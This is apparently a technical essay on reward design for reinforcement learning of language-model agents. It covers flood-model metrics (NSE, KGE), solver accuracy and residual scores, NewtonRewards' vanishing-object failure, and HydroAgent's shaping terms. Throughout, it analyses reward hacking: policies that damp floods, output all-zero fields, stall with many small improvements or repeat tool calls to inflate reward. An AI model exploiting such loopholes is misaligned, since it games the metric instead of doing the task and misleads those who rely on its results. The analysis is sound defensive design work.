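The hydrologists Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split NSE into parts that show what it trades against what. Let r be the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α the ratio of their standard deviations (simulated over observed), and β the difference between their means divided by the observed standard deviation. Expanding the square in the MSE gives

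$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\mu_{\mathrm{sim}} - \mu_{\mathrm{obs}})^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{sim}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{\mathrm{sim}}\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}$$

and dividing by the observed variance turns this into

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2 - \beta^2 = r^2 - (\alpha - r)^2 - \beta^2.$$

The derivative of NSE with respect to α is 2r − 2α, so the best α is r. No real simulation has a perfect correlation, so NSE is always highest when the simulated flow varies less than the river does, and an optimiser gets a higher reward by understating floods. For example, with r = 0.8 and no bias, a damped simulation with α = 0.8 scores 0.64, while one with the right variability scores 0.60.

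The late flood in the table shows the size of this incentive. Its correlation with the record is 0.41. If the model can't correct the timing, perhaps because the rainfall data are off by an hour, it can still raise its score from −0.18 to 0.17 by shrinking every deviation from the mean to 41% of its size. This lowers the peak from 130 to 71.

Damping suits forecasting on ordinary days. At α = r, regressing observed flow on simulated flow gives a slope of 1, so when the model predicts 70, the river averages 70. Regressing simulated flow on observed flow gives a slope of rα, which is r² at the optimum. With r = 0.8, a flood that rises 100 above the mean appears in the simulation as a rise of 64 on average. Gupta and colleagues consider this second regression more sensible for unusual events, because the question there is whether the model would have shown a flood that did happen.

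They tested the argument on 49 Austrian basins with a simple daily model, calibrating its six free parameters once for NSE and once for an alternative criterion described below. Under NSE, only 18% of the basins had simulated variability within 10% of the observed value. Under the alternative, all did, and the correlations were almost the same. On the Zaya River, switching to the alternative changed the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733, the variability ratio from 0.871 to 1.026 and the ratio of mean flows from 1.019 to 1.001. All three moved closer to the ideal value of 1, yet the NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452.

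In HydroAgent, Li and colleagues report that training raised the best NSE on one test gauge from 0.65 to 0.68 but increased the error in the peak ratio by 163%. The reward rose even though the simulated peak, which triggers flood warnings, became less accurate. They attribute this to a volume correction late in the recession, when flow falls after a flood, that shifted water between the peaks. The larger error does not necessarily mean that training damped the peak, because a peak-ratio error can mean a peak that is too low or too high. A large relative increase can also start from a small error. Peak error improved on the other three test gauges.

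NSE also penalizes the same error in total water volume less when flow varies more, because its β term is the bias divided by the observed standard deviation. In the ten-hour record, where the standard deviation is about 37, a model that adds 6 to every hourly value gives 20% too much water but still scores 0.97. On a steadier river with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6, the same error gives an NSE of 0. In the Austrian test, 16% of the basins calibrated on NSE had a volume error of more than 10%.

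If α is free to vary, the best possible score is r² − β², which is negative only when the volume error β is larger in magnitude than the correlation r. Consistent with this, *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) finds that a negative NSE after optimisation implies severe mass-balance errors in the data. A designer who gets such a score therefore has reason to check the rainfall and gauge records before blaming the policy.

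### Kling–Gupta efficiency and cancelling errors

The alternative criterion in the Austrian test was the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). It measures how far a simulation lies from the point where correlation, variability ratio and volume ratio all equal 1:

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (m-1)^2}, \qquad m = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{sim}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{obs}}}$$

Here m is the ratio of the mean flows, so a 20% volume error carries the same penalty on a flashy river as on a steady one. With r = 0.8 and m = 1, the damped simulation scores 0.72 and the one with the right variability scores 0.80, whereas NSE ranks the damped one higher. This removes the incentive to damp, but peaks are still too low on average. At α = 1 the slope rα equals r, so the flood that rises 100 above the mean appears as a rise of 80, compared with 64 under NSE.

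KGE can miss errors in opposite directions, because α and m summarise the whole record and the errors can cancel. Suppose the ten-hour flood happens twice and we compare two simulations.

| Simulation | First peak (observed 130) | Second peak (observed 130) | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flood exact, second flood halved | 130 | 65 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| First flood 50% too high, second flood halved | 195 | 65 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

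Overpredicting the first flood raises the KGE because the surplus offsets the shortage in the other event. The volume ratio improves from 0.75 to exactly 1, which outweighs the loss in correlation. NSE ranks the two simulations correctly because squared errors can't be negative, so they can't cancel each other. A policy trained on KGE could get a higher reward by adding a false alarm to offset a missed flood.

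KGE is also undefined when the simulated flow is constant, because the flow's standard deviation is zero and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero, or NaN. The verifier needs an explicit rule for this case. If the rule sets r to 0, a flat line at the observed mean has a KGE of 1 − √2, or about −0.41. The same line has an NSE of zero, so a KGE of zero does not mark the same level of skill as an NSE of zero.

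### The benchmark and the length of the record

Schaefli and Gupta (2007) argue that a reader needs an appropriate reference value to interpret an NSE. NSE uses the observed mean as its reference, which is very weak on a seasonal river. A snowmelt-fed river might average 10 for half the year and 90 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 10 around each level. The total variance is then 40² + 10² = 1,700. A calendar that predicts 10 or 90 according to the date has a mean squared error of 100 and an NSE of 0.94. The rubric Li and colleagues use to grade calibrations rates anything above 0.85 as very good, so the calendar would earn that rating without using rainfall or physics.

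The usual remedy is to put the seasonal average in the denominator:

$$\mathrm{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{sim}}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{season}}_t)^2}$$

The calendar now scores 0, and a model with an NSE of 0.90 scores −0.70. When training on a single gauge, changing the benchmark only rescales and shifts the scores of all rollouts together, so their order stays the same, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the rescaling. The choice of benchmark still matters when a score is compared with a fixed number, such as a target or a clipping limit, or when scores are averaged over several rivers.

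A score also depends on which floods the record contains. In the two-flood example, the simulation that halves the second flood has an NSE of 0.79. It would score 1.00 on the first flood alone and 0.58 on the second alone. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity to single events among NSE's known faults. Their calibration windows cover about two months, which may contain only a few floods, so a difference of 0.03 between two calibrations could depend on a few hours of data. Gupta and colleagues used five years of daily flow per basin, but even they caution that they did not account for uncertainty in their computed statistics.

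A designer can estimate this uncertainty without new simulations by splitting the record into separate storms, drawing storms at random with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. If the ranking of two calibrations keeps changing between draws, the record isn't enough to tell which is better. Resampling single hours would understate the uncertainty, because neighbouring hours in a flood have similar errors. With only three or four storms, the estimate is rough.

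### Equifinality

Very different parameter sets can fit a record equally well. Hydrologists call this equifinality, a term associated with Keith Beven. In the model Gupta and colleagues used, one parameter sets how much water the soil can store and another affects how quickly wet soil turns rain into runoff. Lowering either should increase the flow, so a decrease in one can compensate for an increase in the other, and the gauge measures only their combined effect.

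Two rollouts can earn the same reward even if they simulate different paths for the water. A calibration with shallow soil and another with deep soil might both match the same two months of flow, then predict different flows for the first storm after a drought. If their simulated flows are identical, no metric that uses only the gauge's flow series can distinguish them. Other observations, such as snow depth or flow at a second gauge upstream, might do so, and physical limits on each parameter at least narrow the choice.

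Some apparent equifinality comes from the metric instead. A simulation with r = α = 0.775 and no bias has the same NSE, 0.60, as one with r = 0.8 and α = 1, but only the first understates floods. Gupta and colleagues, citing Beven and his co-authors, criticise arguments about equifinality for treating simulations with identical NSE values as indistinguishable. Reporting r, α and the bias alongside the NSE distinguishes them. The required change in parameters can also be small. In 14 of the 49 Austrian basins in their results, switching from NSE to KGE moved every parameter by less than 10% of its allowed range.

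### Accuracy scores for equation solvers

RLVP's policy writes programs that solve differential equations, so its verifier compares whole fields instead of one flow series. Cai and colleagues use the normalised root-mean-square error (nRMSE). If û is the program's output and u* is the reference solution, then

$$\mathrm{nRMSE} = \frac{\lVert \hat u - u^* \rVert}{\lVert u^* \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the summed squares over all grid points and output times. A perfect output scores 0 and a field of zeros scores 1. When the reference averages to zero, NSE equals 1 − nRMSE². Otherwise the two differ, because nRMSE does not subtract the mean, and a large constant background makes the errors look small. If water one metre deep carries waves with a root-mean-square height of 5 centimetres, a program that returns perfectly still water has an nRMSE of only 0.05.

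Like NSE, nRMSE favours damping when an error in timing or position remains. Take a sine wave as the reference and a program that returns the wave with amplitude a, shifted by an angle δ. Then

$$\mathrm{nRMSE}^2 = 1 + a^2 - 2a\cos\delta$$

and the best amplitude is cos δ, which plays the role that r plays for a river. If the wave has the right amplitude but is off by a sixth of a wavelength, its nRMSE is 1, no better than returning zeros. Halving the wave improves the score to 0.87. Solvers can damp waves like this by accident, through an effect known as numerical diffusion, and early in training the metric may favour it.

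The incentive to damp fades quickly as accuracy improves. After training, the median error of the best of eight programs was about 6 × 10⁻⁴, where the ideal damping is less than one part in a million. The incentive could matter more for the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and were the hardest family in the set. The best programs from the trained 7-billion-parameter model still had a median error of 0.33 on them.

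A small nRMSE can also hide a large local error. On a 32 × 32 grid where the true field equals 1 everywhere, a single value that is wrong by 32% produces an nRMSE of 0.01. Cai and colleagues count an nRMSE of 0.01 or less as a success, so this result would pass even if the wrong cell were the one next to a wall where an engineer needs the pressure.

### Residuals and trivial solutions

Computing an nRMSE requires a reference solution, which may be expensive or unavailable. An alternative is to substitute the program's output into the equation and measure how far it is from balancing. For advection at speed c, the equation is

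$$u_t + c\,u_x = 0$$

and the residual is whatever the left-hand side comes to. It needs no answer key, and a large residual shows that the output breaks the stated physics.

However, a field of zeros has no slope in space or time, so its residual is zero. The same holds for Burgers' equation and for two other families in RLVP's training set, one combining diffusion with logistic growth and one describing a substance diffusing and sticking to soil. In the two-substance reaction family, the zero field leaves a constant residual of only 0.005. Initial and boundary conditions would rule out most of these outputs, but the equation's residual does not include them. A policy rewarded only for a small residual could therefore learn to output zeros everywhere.

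A correct solution, by contrast, usually has a residual above zero because the verifier estimates the slopes from a finite grid. One example is a sine wave of wavelength 1 moving at speed 2, on RLVP's grid of 64 points with 51 output times over two time units. If the verifier estimates each slope from the two neighbouring points (central differences), the exact solution has a residual of about 4% of the size of either term in the equation. Pushing the residual below that level moves the output away from the exact solution.

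Cai and colleagues therefore compare the output's residual with the reference's own. Writing ρ(u) for the overall size of the residual, their penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{phys}} = \frac{|\rho(\hat u) - \rho(u^*)|}{\rho(u^*) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference has a residual of 0.04, an output with 0.04 has no penalty and one with 0.08 has a penalty of 1. A field of zeros also has a penalty of 1, instead of the perfect score that a plain residual would give it.

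The comparison still uses only one number per field, so a wrong field gets no penalty if its residual is the right size. If a program shifts the sine wave by half a wavelength, the size of the residual doesn't change and the penalty is 0, although the nRMSE is 2, twice that of returning zeros. RLVP excludes the shifted wave by multiplying the residual score by an accuracy score based on nRMSE.

It is hard to tell from the published results how much the residual score adds. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the familiar cases with a single program when trained without the residual, and 68% when trained with the full reward. On equations absent from training, at least one of eight programs succeeded in 33% of cases without the residual and 57% with it. Cai and colleagues did not present these figures as a test of the residual, and the runs may differ in other ways.

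### When objects disappear from videos

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, observed a trivial solution during training. They wanted a video generator to produce objects that fall, fly and slide realistically. Their method, NewtonRewards, estimates each pixel's movement between frames with a separate network that measures optical flow, written φ_t. All five types of motion in their study have constant acceleration, which means that the velocity changes by the same amount at every step. They fine-tuned the generator to minimise

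$$\lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

which is zero when acceleration is constant. It is also zero when nothing moves. Trained on this term alone, the generator drove the velocities to zero and objects vanished from the videos. The formula contains no value for gravity either, so an object that drifts sideways at a steady speed, or accelerates steadily upwards, would satisfy it too.

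Le and colleagues added a second term that they call mass conservation, although it compares visual features and does not measure mass. A pre-trained video network converts each generated frame into a list of visual features, and the term penalises their squared distance from the features of a physically simulated reference video. The term therefore penalises a video in which the object disappears, because a frame without the object has different features from a reference frame that contains it.

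| Training | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Constant-acceleration term only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Mass term only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Both terms | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The version that made objects vanish has the lowest acceleration error in the table. This is probably because small jitters in position produce large apparent accelerations at 16 frames per second, so a still object can score better than a moving one that shakes. Averaged over five quality measures, the same version improved on imitation training by 8.1%, compared with 9.75% with both terms. Someone who read only the averages would have little reason to suspect a problem. Le and colleagues illustrate the failure with the videos.

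The mass term, like RLVP's nRMSE, compares the output with a particular reference. An equation usually has many solutions, all with zero residual, so identifying the right one also takes an initial condition, a boundary condition or a comparison with a known answer.

### One metric, several gates or a weighted sum

A single metric is the easiest reward to understand. Its faults are known beforehand, nobody has to choose weights, and an engineer can trace an odd result to one formula. In HydroAgent, Li and colleagues use NSE as the measure of fit in the reward, but they also show the policy the KGE components, the percentage bias and the peak error after each simulation. The policy can use these diagnostics to decide which multiplier to change, though they do not affect which calibration gets the highest reward. If the calibration with the best NSE reproduces the peak poorly, the policy has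 no incentive to give it up.

Gates turn the other metrics into requirements. The designer might require a volume within 10% of the record and a variability ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, then rank the calibrations that pass by NSE. Gates suit requirements that no gain elsewhere can offset, and a hydrologist can state them without choosing weights. They also improve the metric used for ranking. *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* reports that when the mean and variability are right, NSE reduces to 2r − 1, a linear function of the correlation r. KGE reduces to r under the same conditions, so the two metrics rank every simulation identically.

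If the gate allows a tolerance, the policy still has some incentive to understate variability within it. At r = 0.8, a variability ratio of 0.9 gives an NSE of 0.63 and a ratio of 1 gives 0.60, so a well-trained policy will probably settle at the lower edge. The designer should therefore set that limit at a value users could accept. Strict gates also cause trouble early in training, when nearly every attempt fails and the attempts in a group can't be ranked against each other.

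A weighted sum avoids that problem, since any improvement raises the reward. But it also lets the policy offset a failure on one measure with success on another. With a weight of 0.7 on NSE and 0.3 on a peak-accuracy score, a gain of 0.03 in NSE offsets a loss of 0.07 in peak accuracy. Few hydrologists could say whether that trade-off is reasonable. The weights also mean little unless the terms vary over similar ranges. NSE has no lower limit, so a very negative value can outweigh the other terms.

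A weighted sum can also overlook good compromises. Suppose three calibrations score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two measures. None is worse than another on both, so all three lie on the Pareto front. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme calibrations scores at least 0.5, while the balanced one scores 0.45. Ranking by distance from the ideal point (1, 1) puts the balanced calibration first, because its distance is 0.78 and the others' is 1. KGE uses this distance for correlation, variability and volume, and Gupta and colleagues also give a version with scaling factors for designers who care more about one of them.

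For flood warnings, using gates on volume and peak size and then ranking the rollouts that pass by NSE seems the most defensible choice, provided that enough early rollouts can pass. In NewtonRewards, a weighted sum worked because the mass term penalized vanishing objects, which would otherwise have satisfied the constant-acceleration term trivially. Training on each term separately can reveal such trivial solutions. Whatever the reward, storing the component scores for every rollout takes almost no computation, and plotting peak error beside NSE would show during training if the two diverge.

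## Turning the metric into a reward: clipping, scaling, gates and shaping

A metric only has to rank calibrations, but training maximises an average, so the size of each score matters as well as the order. NSE has no lower limit, so one very bad simulation can outweigh many good ones. Suppose one policy scores an NSE of 0.68 in 95% of its rollouts and −17 in the other 5%, while another always scores 0, the same as a flat line at the mean flow. The first policy averages −0.20 and the second averages 0, so training on the raw NSE would favour the second.

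Li and colleagues' HydroAgent scored −17.53 on one of its four test gauges after the first of two training stages. At that score, the root-mean-square error is 4.3 times the standard deviation of the river's flow. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitated 2,576 fragments of calibration sessions recorded from GPT-5. The second was reinforcement learning on the simulator.

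### Clipping the score

HydroAgent's reward takes NSE*, the best NSE of the episode, and cuts it off at fixed limits:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{NSE}^\star, -1, 1) = \max(-1,\ \min(\mathrm{NSE}^\star, 1))$$

The upper limit has no effect, because an NSE can't exceed 1. The lower limit turns −17 into −1, which raises the first policy's average in the example to 0.60, well ahead of the flat line. In the published results, the SFT-only model averaged −4.79 over the four test gauges and the untrained model averaged −0.14. Clipping each score before averaging gives −0.34 and −0.04, which shrinks the gap from 4.65 to 0.30.

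Clipping also allows a sensible penalty for failure. HydroAgent subtracts 1.0 when an episode never produces a usable evaluation. Without the clip, a policy that usually scored −17 would get a higher reward by never calling `evaluate`. With the clip, a terrible but valid run gets −1 plus a few small rewards for completed steps. That is slightly better than an episode with no usable evaluation, if the missing NSE counts as zero.

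Clipping at −1 gives all runs below −1 the same score. On the largest test basin, the untrained model scored −1.41 and the SFT-only model −2.27, and the clip turns both into −1. A policy that improved from −17 to −1.5 would have learned a good deal about the basin, but its clipped score would not change. If every rollout for a prompt falls below −1, this term cannot rank them. The designer can check for this before training by sampling from the starting policy and counting how many scores fall below −1.

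Researchers working on Atari games met the same trade-off a decade earlier. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on 49 games with a single set of settings. Because the scale of scores varied so much between games, they clipped all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training, according to their description of the method, reproduced in the blog post *Paper 35* (2020). This made it easier to find one learning rate for every game, but the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. If one target is worth 10 points and another 400, an agent trained on clipped rewards goes for whichever it can hit more often. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) observes that clipping changes the objective and sometimes produces qualitatively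 different behaviour.

Agents trained on clipped rewards still did well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of the games, where collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is often a good strategy. Later Atari agents mostly dropped clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues instead rescaled the learning targets to zero mean and unit variance, and others passed the targets through a function that compresses large values.

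HydroAgent's clip distorts the reward less than the Atari clip does. The Atari agents clipped every reward before adding them up, which changed the relative value of almost everything in a game. HydroAgent clips a single score at the end of an episode and leaves scores above −1 unchanged. The clip therefore affects only poor calibrations, which should be most common early in training and on difficult basins.

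### Smooth alternatives

A bounded reward does not need a hard floor. Let e = 1 − NSE, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. One smooth transform is

$$\frac{1}{2-\mathrm{NSE}} = \frac{1}{1+e}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect simulation, 0.5 for a flat line at the mean, and approaches 0 as the fit gets worse.

| NSE | Clipped to [−1, 1] | 1/(2 − NSE) |
|---|---|---|
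| −17.53 | −1 | 0.05 |
| −2.27 | −1 | 0.23 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The transform preserves the ranking of simulations but shrinks the differences between poor ones. Its slope is 1/(2 − NSE)², so raising the NSE by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the transformed score near a perfect NSE, 0.0025 near zero and about 0.00003 near −17.

The changing slope can also make training favor a riskier policy. A policy that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half averages 0.72 after the transform, while one that always scores 0.5 gets 0.67. Under the clipped reward, the two policies have the same average. A flood agency would probably prefer the steady policy, since a calibration with an NSE of 0.1 is close to useless. Any curved transform leaves the single best calibration unchanged but can change which mixture of good and bad calibrations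 has the highest average.

### A test with a random tolerance

RLVP uses an exponential transform, and Cai and colleagues derive it from an ordinary pass/fail test. A fixed test accepts a program when its loss L is no larger than some tolerance ε. But the acceptable error varies between equations and grids, so they treat ε as random and define the reward as the probability that the program passes:

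$$R = P(\varepsilon \ge L)$$

They give ε an exponential distribution with mean T, whose density is e^(−ε/T)/T. The probability of a tolerance of at least L is then

$$R = \int_L^\infty \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-\varepsilon/T}\,d\varepsilon = e^{-L/T}$$

The verifier computes the probability directly instead of sampling a tolerance, so the same output always gets the same reward. For accuracy, L is the nRMSE and T is 0.05.

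| nRMSE | Reward e^(−nRMSE/0.05) | Fixed test at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | pass |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | pass |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | fail |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | fail |

Most of the reward's range lies between errors of 0.01 and 0.1. Reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds less than 0.02 to the reward, and halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the reward only from 0.000006 to 0.0025. A larger T would better distinguish poor programs from one another but would barely distinguish good ones. With T = 0.5, errors of 0.001 and 0.01 earn rewards of 0.998 and 0.980.

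Cai and colleagues choose the exponential distribution because it has the highest entropy of any distribution of non-negative numbers with a given mean, so it assumes the least beyond that mean. This is a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that engineers' tolerances follow such a curve. Other distributions give other rewards, including the two transforms above. If the tolerance on e is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of passing is 1 − e/2 up to e = 2 and zero after that, which is the clipped NSE rescaled to between 0 and 1. The transform 1/(1 + e) corresponds to a distribution whose tail is so long that its mean is infinite, and a simulation with an NSE of −17.53 still passes 5% of the time. A designer who struggles to choose between formulas can instead ask what share of users would accept an error of a given size.

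The scale of the loss needs as much attention as T does. In training, Cai and colleagues divide the error by the root-mean-square size of the reference solution, but in evaluation they divide it by the reference's range (maximum minus minimum). For a sine wave, the range is about 2.8 times the root-mean-square size. A program that just passes the evaluation's threshold of 0.01 therefore has a training loss of 0.028 and a reward of 0.57, rather than the 0.82 that the table gives for a loss of 0.01.

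### Multiplying by a gate

RLVP's full reward multiplies three factors:

$$R = V \cdot e^{-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{traj}}/0.05} \cdot e^{-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{phys}}/2}$$

V is the validity gate. The other two factors score the output's accuracy and how close its residual is in size to the reference's residual.

Adding the terms instead of multiplying them would create an incentive to write programs that run without solving the equation. If the reward were 0.3V + 0.7e^(−L_traj/0.05), a program that tries to solve a difficult equation, crashes four times out of five and is otherwise nearly perfect would average about 0.2. A program that returns an array of zeros always runs, so it would get 0.3, and training would favour it. Under the product, the program that returns zeros gets about a billionth, and the other still averages about 0.2.

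The two graded factors are less strict than the gate. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so for valid programs the reward is

$$R = e^{-(20\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{traj}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{phys}})}$$

which contains a weighted sum. A program can offset an increase of 1 in the residual loss by lowering its nRMSE by 0.025. An output with twice the reference's residual loses 39% of its reward, whereas one that fails the gate loses everything. In terms of random tolerances, the product is the chance of passing both tests when the tolerances are independent.

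Multiplying a score by a pass/fail gate works only if the score can't be negative. If a calibration has a clipped NSE of −0.5 and fails a check on water volume, multiplying by zero raises its reward to 0. A designer gating HydroAgent's metric can avoid this by using 1/(2 − NSE) or by rescaling the clipped score to run from 0 to 1.

Gates also give every failure the same reward, so a program with one missing bracket earns zero, just as a page of nonsense does. In Cai and colleagues' evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no valid programs before training for three of RLVP's eight equation families (Darcy flow, incompressible flow and shallow water). Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning would probably have had almost no reward signal to learn from on those families.

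### What the accuracy factor adds

Cai and colleagues tested the accuracy factor by training the 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with the gate as the whole reward (R = V) and once with the gate multiplied by accuracy. Neither run used the residual. In the results below, pass@1 is the average chance that a single program solves a test case, and pass@8 is the share of cases that at least one of eight programs solves.

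| | Seen equations, gate only | Seen equations, gate × accuracy | Unseen equations, gate only | Unseen equations, gate × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| pass@8 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Median error, best of eight | 0.0010 | 0.00062 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The gate alone worked surprisingly well on seen equations, even though an array of zeros would pass it. The model had already imitated a bank of accurate solvers, so its programs were probably accurate whenever they ran, and much of the remaining task was to make them run. On unseen equations, where the model had no solver to imitate, the gate-only run did no better than imitation alone, which had reached 0.04 on pass@1 and 0.28 on pass@8. Adding accuracy to the reward improved both scores, and the share of programs that ran rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

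These comparisons use small samples. Each model wrote eight programs for each of eight seen equations, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.71 is about 8 programs out of 64. Cai and colleagues give no error bars for it. All the measures in the table moved in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the measures aren't independent because they come from the same programs.

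Cai and colleagues conclude that continuous accuracy adds a lot beyond binary feedback. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because its binary reward contained no information about accuracy. A third run, with the gate multiplied by a pass/fail test at an nRMSE of 0.01, would show whether the benefit comes from a graded score or from checking the answer at all.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

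An RLVP rollout is one program, but a HydroAgent episode can last 50 turns, and a single score at the end does little to show which turns helped. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Work on language models now uses the term loosely. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for clipping, shifting and extra signals such as response length. In the older, narrower sense, shaping means adding a bonus to the original reward, and there is a theorem about when such a bonus is safe.

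Badly chosen bonuses can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Let s be the state, meaning everything that determines what can happen next, and let Φ(s) be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, a potential-based bonus pays

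$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Their theorem says that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. It also says that no other form is safe in general: for any bonus that can't be written this way, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

The proof of the first part is short. Add up the discounted bonuses over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

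$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected reward shifts by that same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The same result holds in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because the last term shrinks to zero.

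With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give as the intuition behind the theorem. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle gains a bonus as it approaches the goal and loses it when it moves away again, so riding in a circle earns no net bonus.

The theorem implies that a potential-based bonus has no effect when the trainer adds all the rewards of a rollout into one total and subtracts the group average. The bonus adds the same constant to every rollout from the same prompt, and the subtraction removes it. The bonus is useful in methods that learn a value for each action. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a learner makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial values, so the bonus works as a head start. HydroAgent doesn't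 learn these values, so if its rewards are summed over a rollout, any step bonus that affects training also changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

### HydroAgent's reward, term by term

Li and colleagues pay a reward after each turn t:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{turn}} = \begin{cases} +0.02 & \text{valid set\_parameters} \\ +0.05 & \text{valid run\_simulation} \\ \Delta\mathrm{NSE}_t & \text{valid evaluate} \\ -0.5 & \text{parse\_failure} \end{cases}$$

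and another at the end of the episode:

$$r_{\mathrm{end}} = c + 0.5\,h + 0.02\,E + 0.1\,\max(0,\ I - 1) - z$$

ΔNSE_t is the change in the best NSE so far. In the second formula, c is the clipped NSE*, and h is 1 if NSE* exceeds a target and 0 otherwise. The target depends on the gauge and is 0.8075 for the main test gauge. E is the number of valid evaluations, and I is the number of evaluations that beat the previous best. The last term, z, is 1 if the episode never produces a usable evaluation and 0 otherwise. `parse_failure` is also the name of the tool that writes a diagnosis, but the penalty presumably applies to malformed tool calls, since a 0.5 penalty for each diagnosis would discourage the policy from calling the tool.

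The formula does not specify how the turn rewards combine with the terminal reward. This example assumes that the trainer adds them, and leaves out ΔNSE for now. Each cycle of setting parameters, running the simulation and evaluating it earns 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.09, plus another 0.10 if it improves on the earlier best by any amount. One rollout might pass the target in three cycles, reaching 0.82, while another spends 48 of its 50 turns on sixteen cycles of small improvements and ends at 0.60. Every evaluation in both rollouts is an improvement.

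| Source of reward | Three cycles, NSE 0.82 | Sixteen cycles, NSE 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting parameters and running simulations | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| Clipped NSE | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Target bonus | 0.50 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Improvements after the first | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Total | 1.79 | 3.54 |

The worse calibration receives almost twice as much reward. Even seven small improvements ending at an NSE of 0.60 would receive 1.83, more than the three-cycle rollout. Reaching the target also ends the episode, so the better rollout cannot collect the remaining rewards. The highest total reward, 4.26, comes from approaching the target in tiny steps and passing it only at the end, with a final NSE of 0.82.

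A potential-based bonus would not have this problem, because it depends only on where an episode starts and ends. The improvement bonus also depends on the number of steps in between, so going from 0.20 to 0.60 in eight steps earns 0.70 more than doing it in one, or 0.10 for each extra step. The rewards for tool calls don't require any progress. A policy that set the parameters once, ran the same simulation 48 times and evaluated it once would earn 2.44 with an NSE of zero, if the environment accepted the repeats and did not end the episode early.

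The target bonus makes the reward jump abruptly. Raising the final NSE from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.51 to the reward, slightly more than raising it from 0.30 to 0.80. A two-month gauge record can't support such a sharp distinction between 0.80 and 0.81.

### The change-in-NSE term

The turn reward ΔNSE_t looks like a potential-based bonus with Φ equal to the best NSE so far. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the general distinction: direct shaping pays for the current level of a quantity, while potential-based shaping pays for improvement in it. Over an episode the changes telescope to

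$$\sum_t \Delta\mathrm{NSE}_t = \mathrm{NSE}^\star - B_0$$

where B₀ is the best NSE at the start, before any evaluation. The potential of the final state isn't set to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the term counts NSE* a second time, without a clip. That would be fairly harmless if B₀ were the same for every rollout on a gauge. But Li and colleagues do not define B₀, and one natural choice in code is to let the first evaluation set it.

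One rollout might start with a terrible guess, an NSE of −17, and end at 0.60, while another starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.70.

| Starting value B₀ | Sum of changes, terrible first guess | Sum of changes, good first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| NSE of the default parameters, say 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| NSE of the first evaluation | 17.60 | 0.20 |

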